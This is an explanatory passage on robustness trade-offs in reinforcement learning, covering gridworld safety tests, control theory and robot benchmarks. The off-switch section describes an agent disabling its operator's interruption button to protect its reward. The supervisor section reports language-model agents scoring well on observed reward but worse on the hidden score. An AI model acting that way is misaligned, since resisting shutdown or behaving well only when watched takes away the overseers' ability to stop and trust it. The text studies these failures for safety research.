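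In *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026), the agent is more likely to slip on six squares near the cliff in icy conditions, and a fall carries a penalty of 50. The short path is comparatively safe in clear weather, but a detour is often better when there is ice. If those six squares were the only dangerous ones on the short path, a four-step detour would be worthwhile above a slip rate of about 4 / (6 × 50), or 1.3 per cent, ignoring discounting. The learner has to infer where the ice is from noisy signs of the weather. An agent that can do this gives up reward for a safety margin only when it is likely to need one.

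### AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced nine small environments from DeepMind as minimal safety checks. The researchers argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such simple settings is unlikely to behave safely in complicated ones. In most of the environments, the agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step.

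Leike and colleagues train the agent on a reward function but score it with a performance function that it never sees. In four of their nine environments, the robustness problems, the two functions are identical, but some difficulty makes the reward harder to earn. In the other five, the specification problems, the reward function leaves out something the designer cares about. An agent earns more reward by overcoming a robustness problem, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function.

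"AI Safety Gridworlds" reports tests of two deep learning agents: Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, and A2C, which adjusts its policy directly. Its lava world environment is the closest to the test procedure above. The agent learns to cross a bridge over a lava lake, and is then tested with the bridge moved by one square. In the test, Rainbow's average return was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. The average return does not distinguish between these two failures.

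The whisky environment gives a similar result to the cliff. A flask on the way to the goal earns a bonus of 5, but drinking it makes the agent act at random 90 per cent of the time. Rainbow with its usual Q-learning update drinks the whisky because it values the state after drinking as if it could still walk straight to the goal. With a SARSA update, the same agent learns to avoid the flask.

In the island environment, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into the surrounding water, even while it is learning. Both agents learned to solve the task, but each entered the water more than 100 times during training. Measuring only the trained agents would miss these mistakes, so if they matter, the catastrophe count has to include them.

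The specification problems also put a price on caution. In one of them a box blocks the way to the goal, and the quickest route pushes it into a corner, from which the agent cannot retrieve it. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the returns:

| Route | Observed reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Detour and push it sideways | 43 | 43 |

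The detour lowers the agent's score by 2 if nobody minds where the box ends up and raises it by 8 if somebody does. An agent that doesn't know which is true should take the detour if it estimates the chance that somebody minds at above 2 / (2 + 8), or 20 per cent.

The off-switch environment shows that a safety margin can itself be unsafe. The path to the goal crosses a square where an operator has a 0.5 probability of stopping the agent for the rest of the run. The agent can first press a button that disables this interruption. The direct route takes 8 steps and the route via the button takes 12, so pressing the button lowers the return by 4 on a run with no interruption. On a run of up to 100 steps where the agent would otherwise be interrupted, pressing it raises the return from −100 to 38. By the break-even rule, pressing the button raises the expected return if the probability of interruption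 is above about 3 per cent. A worst-case learner would press it too. But the designers want the agent to accept interruptions, and pressing the button protects the agent's reward by taking away its operator's ability to stop it.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four large language models on text versions of the environments, without training them on the tasks or telling them the objectives. All four came close to the maximum on the island and whisky tasks. In lava world, where the maximum is about 40, the best model averaged −7 and the other three scored between −34 and −55.

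Smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, did well after reinforcement learning on lava world itself, but this is easier than coping with a change that the agent has never met. Leike and colleagues had avoided training on many variants of the map because the test would then hardly require the agent to generalise.

Training did not fix the specification problems. In one environment, the agent can take a shortcut across a square that carries a penalty. The observed reward includes this penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes it. After training, the largest model earned an observed reward of about 40 but a hidden score of only about 25.

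Çağatan and Zhao also found a high score that did not reflect safe behaviour. One model did very well in the off-switch environment because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect and walked straight into it. Reading a few complete runs can catch such cases.

### How comparisons mislead

A robust method can look better than it is when the baseline is badly tuned. Patterson and colleagues demonstrate this with DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning. On a simulated moon landing, DQN with default settings from another task did much worse than an algorithm presented as new, which was also Q-learning with a neural network. Retuning DQN for the task greatly improved its score. Researchers usually know their own method best and spend the most time on it, so Patterson and colleagues recommend erring toward a small advantage for the baseline. The FrozenLake comparison from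 2017 had a similar weakness.

A baseline for robust learning should also have access to the same information as the robust method. Domain randomisation, for example, trains an ordinary learner across many variants of a task and maximises its average return. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) found in *RRLS* that it beat every robust method on average performance in tests on simulated robots. In several tasks it also had a better worst case than RARL, which trains the agent against an adversary. An ordinary learner trained only on the nominal task would have been a much weaker baseline.

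A second warning sign is a test that draws its changes from the same uncertainty set used in training. The methods in that comparison can all sample from the whole set during training, so the test measures how well they have learned conditions they already know. This is legitimate to measure, but it doesn't show how an agent copes with an error its designer did not foresee. In the driving task from the previous section, by contrast, obstacles appeared on the road only in the test. Careful experimenters report results both inside the set and outside it, where a margin against one error can reduce performance under another.

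Averages can also hide rare, severe failures, especially when researchers drop the worst runs. Leike and colleagues trained each agent with 20 seeds and disclosed that they dropped the worst five because A2C was unstable. This made their curves less noisy, but if a method failed completely on one seed in five, it could also remove every failure from the results.

Patterson and colleagues found rare failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. In a cliff world, a few agents learned to jump off the cliff immediately in every episode. In another task, about 5 per cent of agents performed very badly, and ten runs have a 60 per cent chance of including none of them. An experimenter who misses these agents will overestimate the mean and underestimate the spread, and so will be too confident in the wrong result. With three seeds, the number that *Robust Gymnasium* uses for its single-agent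 tests, the chance of missing such a failure is 86 per cent.

A limit on the length of a run can also hide failures. If each step gives a reward of -1 and the simulator stops after 200 steps, an agent that is permanently stuck loses only 200. When Patterson and colleagues raised the limit from 200 to 10,000 steps in a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, the same learning algorithm looked worse and much more variable. Such a limit makes L too small in the break-even rule, which understates the margin's value.

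The break-even probability gives a rough idea of how many runs are enough. If a margin is worthwhile only when the catastrophe rate exceeds 4 per cent, a handful of runs without a catastrophe is weak evidence about whether the agent needs one, because it takes 74 such runs to rule out a rate of 4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

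## Whether the toy results hold in larger systems

In the small problems in earlier sections, robustness seemed to lower nominal performance, the loss seemed to grow with the radius, and settings between the two extremes often seemed to do best. Researchers could check these results exactly because they could compute the best policies. No one can do that for a simulated robot, so a measured loss may come from the robust objective or from imperfect training. In linear-quadratic control, an intermediate case, the states are continuous and can have many dimensions, but researchers can still compute the best policies.

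### Random noise plus an adversary

A linear-quadratic controller keeps a system, such as an aircraft, close to a target state. The system's deviation x from the target changes at each step according to

next x = Ax + Bu + w + δ,

where u is the control action, the matrices A and B describe the system, and w is random noise with mean zero. The controller pays a cost that is quadratic in the deviation and in the control effort. In the ordinary problem δ is zero. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, let an adversary choose δ to raise the cost. The adversary sees the state and the noise so far, and its average squared push cannot exceed a budget ε, which plays the role of the radius. Removing the noise and keeping the adversary gives the pure worst-case problem, which engineers call H∞ control.

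The simplest case has one dimension. The deviation persists unless the controller acts, the noise has variance 1, and the cost of each step is x² + u². The controller removes a share k of the deviation at every step. The table shows the results of applying Lee and colleagues' equations to this case, with an adversary budget of 1.

| Controller | Share removed, k | Cost with noise only | Cost with adversary only | Cost with both |
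|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.62 | 1.62 | 3.62 | 7.58 |
| Mixed | 0.77 | 1.68 | 2.69 | 7.10 |
| Worst-case | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |

The nominal controller corrects only part of each deviation because effort is penalized and random pushes tend to cancel out. The worst-case controller removes the whole deviation at once because an adversary's steady push does not cancel out. When both disturbances are present, the worst-case controller does worse than the nominal one, and the mixed controller does best.

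The nominal loss also grows with the budget ε. Under noise alone, the best controller for ε = 0.1 has a cost 0.8 per cent higher than the nominal controller's. The increase is 4 per cent for ε = 1 and approaches 24 per cent as the budget grows without limit.

The first steps away from the nominal controller are cheap for a general reason. In this example, the extra nominal cost is exactly

2.62 × (variance of x) × (k − 0.62)²,

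so a small change in k adds very little. The saving against the adversary is roughly proportional to the change in k, so it is larger at first. A similar formula holds in any number of dimensions.

How much nominal performance is lost to robustness depends on the system. Lee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the extra nominal cost that rises when the controls have little influence over some direction of the state. They also prove a lower bound that rises when disturbances can easily move the system under the nominal controller. If each unit of effort in the one-dimensional example moves the system only 0.3 units, the nominal controller has a cost of 3.9 under noise alone and the worst-case controller has a cost of 12.1. Full robustness then triples the cost instead of raising it by a quarter.

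Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a system with two states, where the controls act on the second state and affect the first only through a link of adjustable strength. As they strengthened the link, the gap between the nominal and robust controllers shrank. They also tested a linear model of a Boeing 747. Under pure noise, the nominal controller did best and the mixed controller came close. The mixed controller had not been designed for noise whose mean drifted slowly up and down, but under those conditions it outperformed the nominal controller, the worst-case controller and an older compromise between those two.

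Although δ is an additive disturbance, it can represent some errors in the dynamics. The worst-case δ is a fixed matrix times the state the system would otherwise enter, so it has the same effect as changing A and B.

### Robots with altered bodies

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table of values, and researchers must estimate the trade-off from test runs. The robot experiments described below change the dynamics, the actions or the observations, but not the rewards. For uncertain rewards, the closest large test is the earlier digit task, where caution reduced performance only slightly on familiar images.

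*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) reports an early set of DeepMind experiments with altered dynamics. The learner was given three versions of each task, such as a pendulum with an arm of 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 metres, but the agent acted only in the nominal version. For each update, the robust learner computed the next state in all three versions and used the lowest value, while a "soft-robust" learner used the average.

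The robust agent outperformed the ordinary one in all nine tasks when tested on versions that none of the agents had seen. Training the ordinary agent for three times as many episodes did not close the gap in the two tasks where Mankowitz and colleagues tried it. They also describe the robust agents as competitive in the nominal environment, but they base this on performance curves for only those two tasks, where any nominal loss was small.

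The soft-robust agent never outperformed the fully robust one, but the test conditions favoured full robustness, so this result may not contradict the finding that intermediate settings do best. The nominal model was always the smallest variation in the training set, and the pendulum test used arms of 1.5 to 1.7 metres, longer than any in training. In the machine-replacement problem, the best compromise likewise depended on how far the true costs were from the nominal ones. The choice of test may also explain why an agent trained on a random mix of the three versions did badly here, while domain randomisation had the best average performance in the later comparison by Zouitine's group.

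Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, studied the radius itself. They used Kullback-Leibler sets with a target radius of 1, which is very large. In the earlier stop-or-continue problem, it would let nature raise the probability of the bad state from 10 per cent to 69 per cent. One agent trained at this radius from the start. Another began with a small radius and increased it according to the rule

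new radius = old radius + λ[2α(target − old radius) − γβ/(1 − γ)].

λ sets the step size, α sets the pull towards the target, and β measures how quickly the worst-case value falls as the radius grows. The radius therefore grows slowly while increasing it would sharply reduce the worst-case value.

The table shows returns for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, when each physical parameter varied randomly by up to 10 or 50 per cent. PPO and SAC are standard deep learning algorithms.

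| Training | PPO, 10% | PPO, 50% | SAC, 10% | SAC, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,625 | 611 | 4,130 | 849 |
| Fixed radius of 1 | 477 | 293 | 4,001 | 805 |
| Adaptive radius | 2,015 | 636 | 5,212 | 1,662 |

With PPO, the fixed radius reduced performance by more than two thirds under small changes and by half under large ones. The agent lost return without gaining protection in either condition, so this was not a trade-off. With SAC, the same radius made little difference. These results suggest that PPO failed to learn a good policy for such a pessimistic objective, not that every policy this robust must perform so badly.

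The adaptive agent did best in all four columns, but the evidence is noisy. With five seeds, the 95 per cent interval for ordinary SAC at 10 per cent variation is 4,130 ± 1,129. Part of the adaptive agent's advantage may come from ending at a smaller, intermediate radius, because the rule stops changing the radius while it is still γβ / (2α(1 − γ)) below the target. A schedule that raised the radius steadily to 1 gave PPO a return of 896 at 10 per cent variation, which is better than with the fixed radius but well below ordinary training.

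Satheesh and colleagues report no results without disturbances, so the exact loss in nominal performance cannot be calculated from their experiments. However, the adaptive agent's gains under disturbances are consistent with the broader *RobustRLlib* comparison.

### Disturbed observations

An altered body changes what an agent's actions do, whereas a faulty camera can make the agent choose an action that suits a different state. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, trained agents against an attacker who can slightly change every observation. For each state, their method works out which actions the attacker could make the agent take. A second value network then learns to estimate the return if the attacker always induces the worst of these actions. They train the agent to raise both this worst-case value and the ordinary one, and to act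 consistently when its observations change slightly, especially in states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the return.

The next table compares this method with ordinary PPO on four simulated robots. "Attacked" is the lowest average return under any of five kinds of attack.

| Robot | Ordinary | Ordinary, attacked | Robust | Robust, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | −660 | 6,032 | 4,269 |
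| Hopper | 3,167 | 160 | 3,616 | 2,390 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 804 | 4,156 | 2,722 |
| Ant | 5,687 | −2,580 | 5,596 | 3,164 |

Only HalfCheetah shows a clear nominal loss, of 15 per cent. For the other three robots, the difference without attacks is smaller than one standard deviation of the ordinary agent's returns. The protection is large in every case, but the returns under attack are the worst that known attacks could produce, and a stronger attack might lower them further.

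On four Atari games, where the attacker changes pixels, the robust agent scored 0 to 8 per cent lower than an ordinary deep Q-learner when neither was attacked. In Pong, both agents scored the maximum of 21 without an attack. Under the worst attack, the robust agent scored 19.7 and the ordinary one scored −21.

Liang and colleagues also varied the weight κ on the worst-case value between 0 and 1 for three of the robots. As κ increased, returns under attack rose and unattacked returns fell, as on the trade-off curves for small problems. But κ multiplies a term that is added to the ordinary objective, so the sweep did not test training on the worst-case value alone. If both terms are on the same scale, κ = 1 gives nominal and worst-case performance equal weight, and the sweep covers only the half of the curve nearer the nominal end. In small problems, that half offered the most protection for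 the least loss of nominal performance.

A designer can also limit the nominal loss directly. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that first trains for return, then looks for the most robust policy whose return stays within a chosen tolerance of the best return found. The paper tests this with a tolerance of 1 per cent on small grids where the agent sees only nearby squares.

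| Task | Ordinary PPO, no noise | Ordinary PPO, noise | Robust PPO, no noise | Robust PPO, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in a lava wall | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lava crossing | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Moving obstacles | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

The robust agent in the table trained with the same kind of noise used in the test. A version trained with a different kind scored 0.93, 0.89 and 0.61 under the test noise, so most of the protection carried over, though less did with moving obstacles.

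Jarne Ornia and colleagues define robustness as a small drop in return when noise appears. An agent that ignores its observations and always acts the same way is perfectly robust in this sense, however low its return. The tolerance on return rules out such policies.

### Why a robust agent can win on the nominal task

The ordinary agent in an experiment is only an attempt to find the nominally optimal policy, π_nom, and the robust agent is only an attempt to find the best robust policy, π_rob. The measured nominal loss is therefore

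cost of robustness + robust agent's shortfall − ordinary agent's shortfall,

where each shortfall is the difference in nominal performance between the trained agent and the policy it was meant to find. If robust training reduces the shortfall by more than the cost of robustness, the robust agent scores higher even when nothing goes wrong.

Hopper, a one-legged robot, may be such a case. Ordinary PPO's returns averaged 3,167 with a standard deviation of 542. An earlier robust method, which only trains the network to act alike on similar observations, averaged 3,705 with a standard deviation of 2, so ordinary PPO had evidently not found the best nominal policy.

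In *ADARL*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) explain how limiting a network's complexity can help. They restrict the rank of its weight matrices, which is roughly the number of independent patterns the network can use. A network with too few patterns cannot represent a good policy, while one with too many also fits noise in the training data. In their simplified linear model, an error in the data is divided by the strength of the weakest pattern kept, so an error of 0.01 can become 0.1 if that strength is 0.1, but 1 if it is 0.01. Dropping the weakest patterns may therefore improve the policy under nominal dynamics too.

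The agents trained on dynamics that varied between episodes and were then tested on the nominal dynamics. The table compares them with RNAC, a method that plans for the worst case.

| Robot | Limited rank, varied training | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,110 | 1,542 |
| Walker | 3,992 | 1,907 |
| Ant | 3,067 | 1,022 |
| Humanoid | 5,429 | 2,351 |

Li and colleagues attribute the low scores of worst-case training to excessive caution and errors in its value estimates, but their comparison does not separate the two causes. It also lacks an ordinary agent trained only on the nominal dynamics, so it shows that one robust method loses less performance than another but does not show that robustness can be achieved without any loss.

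Varied training probably also helps by giving a robot more practice at recovering from stumbles. A robot whose weight or joints change between episodes stumbles more often, and this practice is useful whenever it stumbles under nominal conditions.

### When the optimal policy is already robust

If better training can shrink the nominal loss, some problems may have no trade-off at all. The argument is strongest for small disturbances of the observations. Suppose that in every state the agent can reach, the optimal policy would still choose the optimal action for any observation the disturbance could produce. The same policy is then best both with and without the disturbance.

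Jarne Ornia and colleagues give a weaker condition. For each state, they compare the value of following the policy with the value of taking one action chosen from the noisy observation and then following the policy again. If the two values are equal in every state, that kind of noise does not reduce the return, though it may still change the agent's actions when the alternatives are equally good. They also prove that, in the problems they consider, some reward functions make every policy perfectly robust, while under others the only perfectly robust policies are those whose action probabilities the noise does not change.

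The condition fails where a small misreading leads to a disastrous action. Suppose a car must brake at least 20 metres before an obstacle and loses a little time if it brakes earlier. With a perfect sensor, the best policy brakes at a reading of 20. If the sensor can overstate the distance by a metre, the car must brake at a reading of 21 to be safe. It then brakes a metre too early whenever the sensor is right, and better training cannot recover the lost time.

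Even if the optimal policy is robust, a network that approximates it may not be. Deep Q-learning usually minimises the average squared Bellman error (the gap between the two sides of the equation for the Q-values), and this average can be small even when a few errors are large. Suppose the best action is worth 0.1 more than the next best, and the network's estimates are exact except on one input in 10,000, where it overrates the next best action by 1 and so chooses it. The mean squared error is only 0.0001, and an ordinary test would seldom reveal the mistake, but an attacker who can produce that input can exploit it. Training that limits the largest error instead of the average could remove this weakness without making the policy more cautious.

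The experiments support this view in some tasks. In Pong and the lava-gap task, robust agents matched the ordinary agent without disturbances and lost little or nothing when disturbances were added. On HalfCheetah, one robust method scored 3,632 without an attack and 2,512 under the worst attack, while the method of Liang and colleagues scored 6,032 and 4,269, so the first method's heavy nominal loss was avoidable. But none of the five robust methods in that comparison came within 800 points of the ordinary agent's score of 7,117 without an attack. We cannot tell whether the remaining loss is necessary without knowing the best possible policies.

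The argument does not apply to wrong rewards or dynamics, because these can change which action is best in the true state. For example, no amount of training can make an agent optimal in every case if it must commit to a policy for choosing between the safe and the risky action before learning the risky action's true mean.
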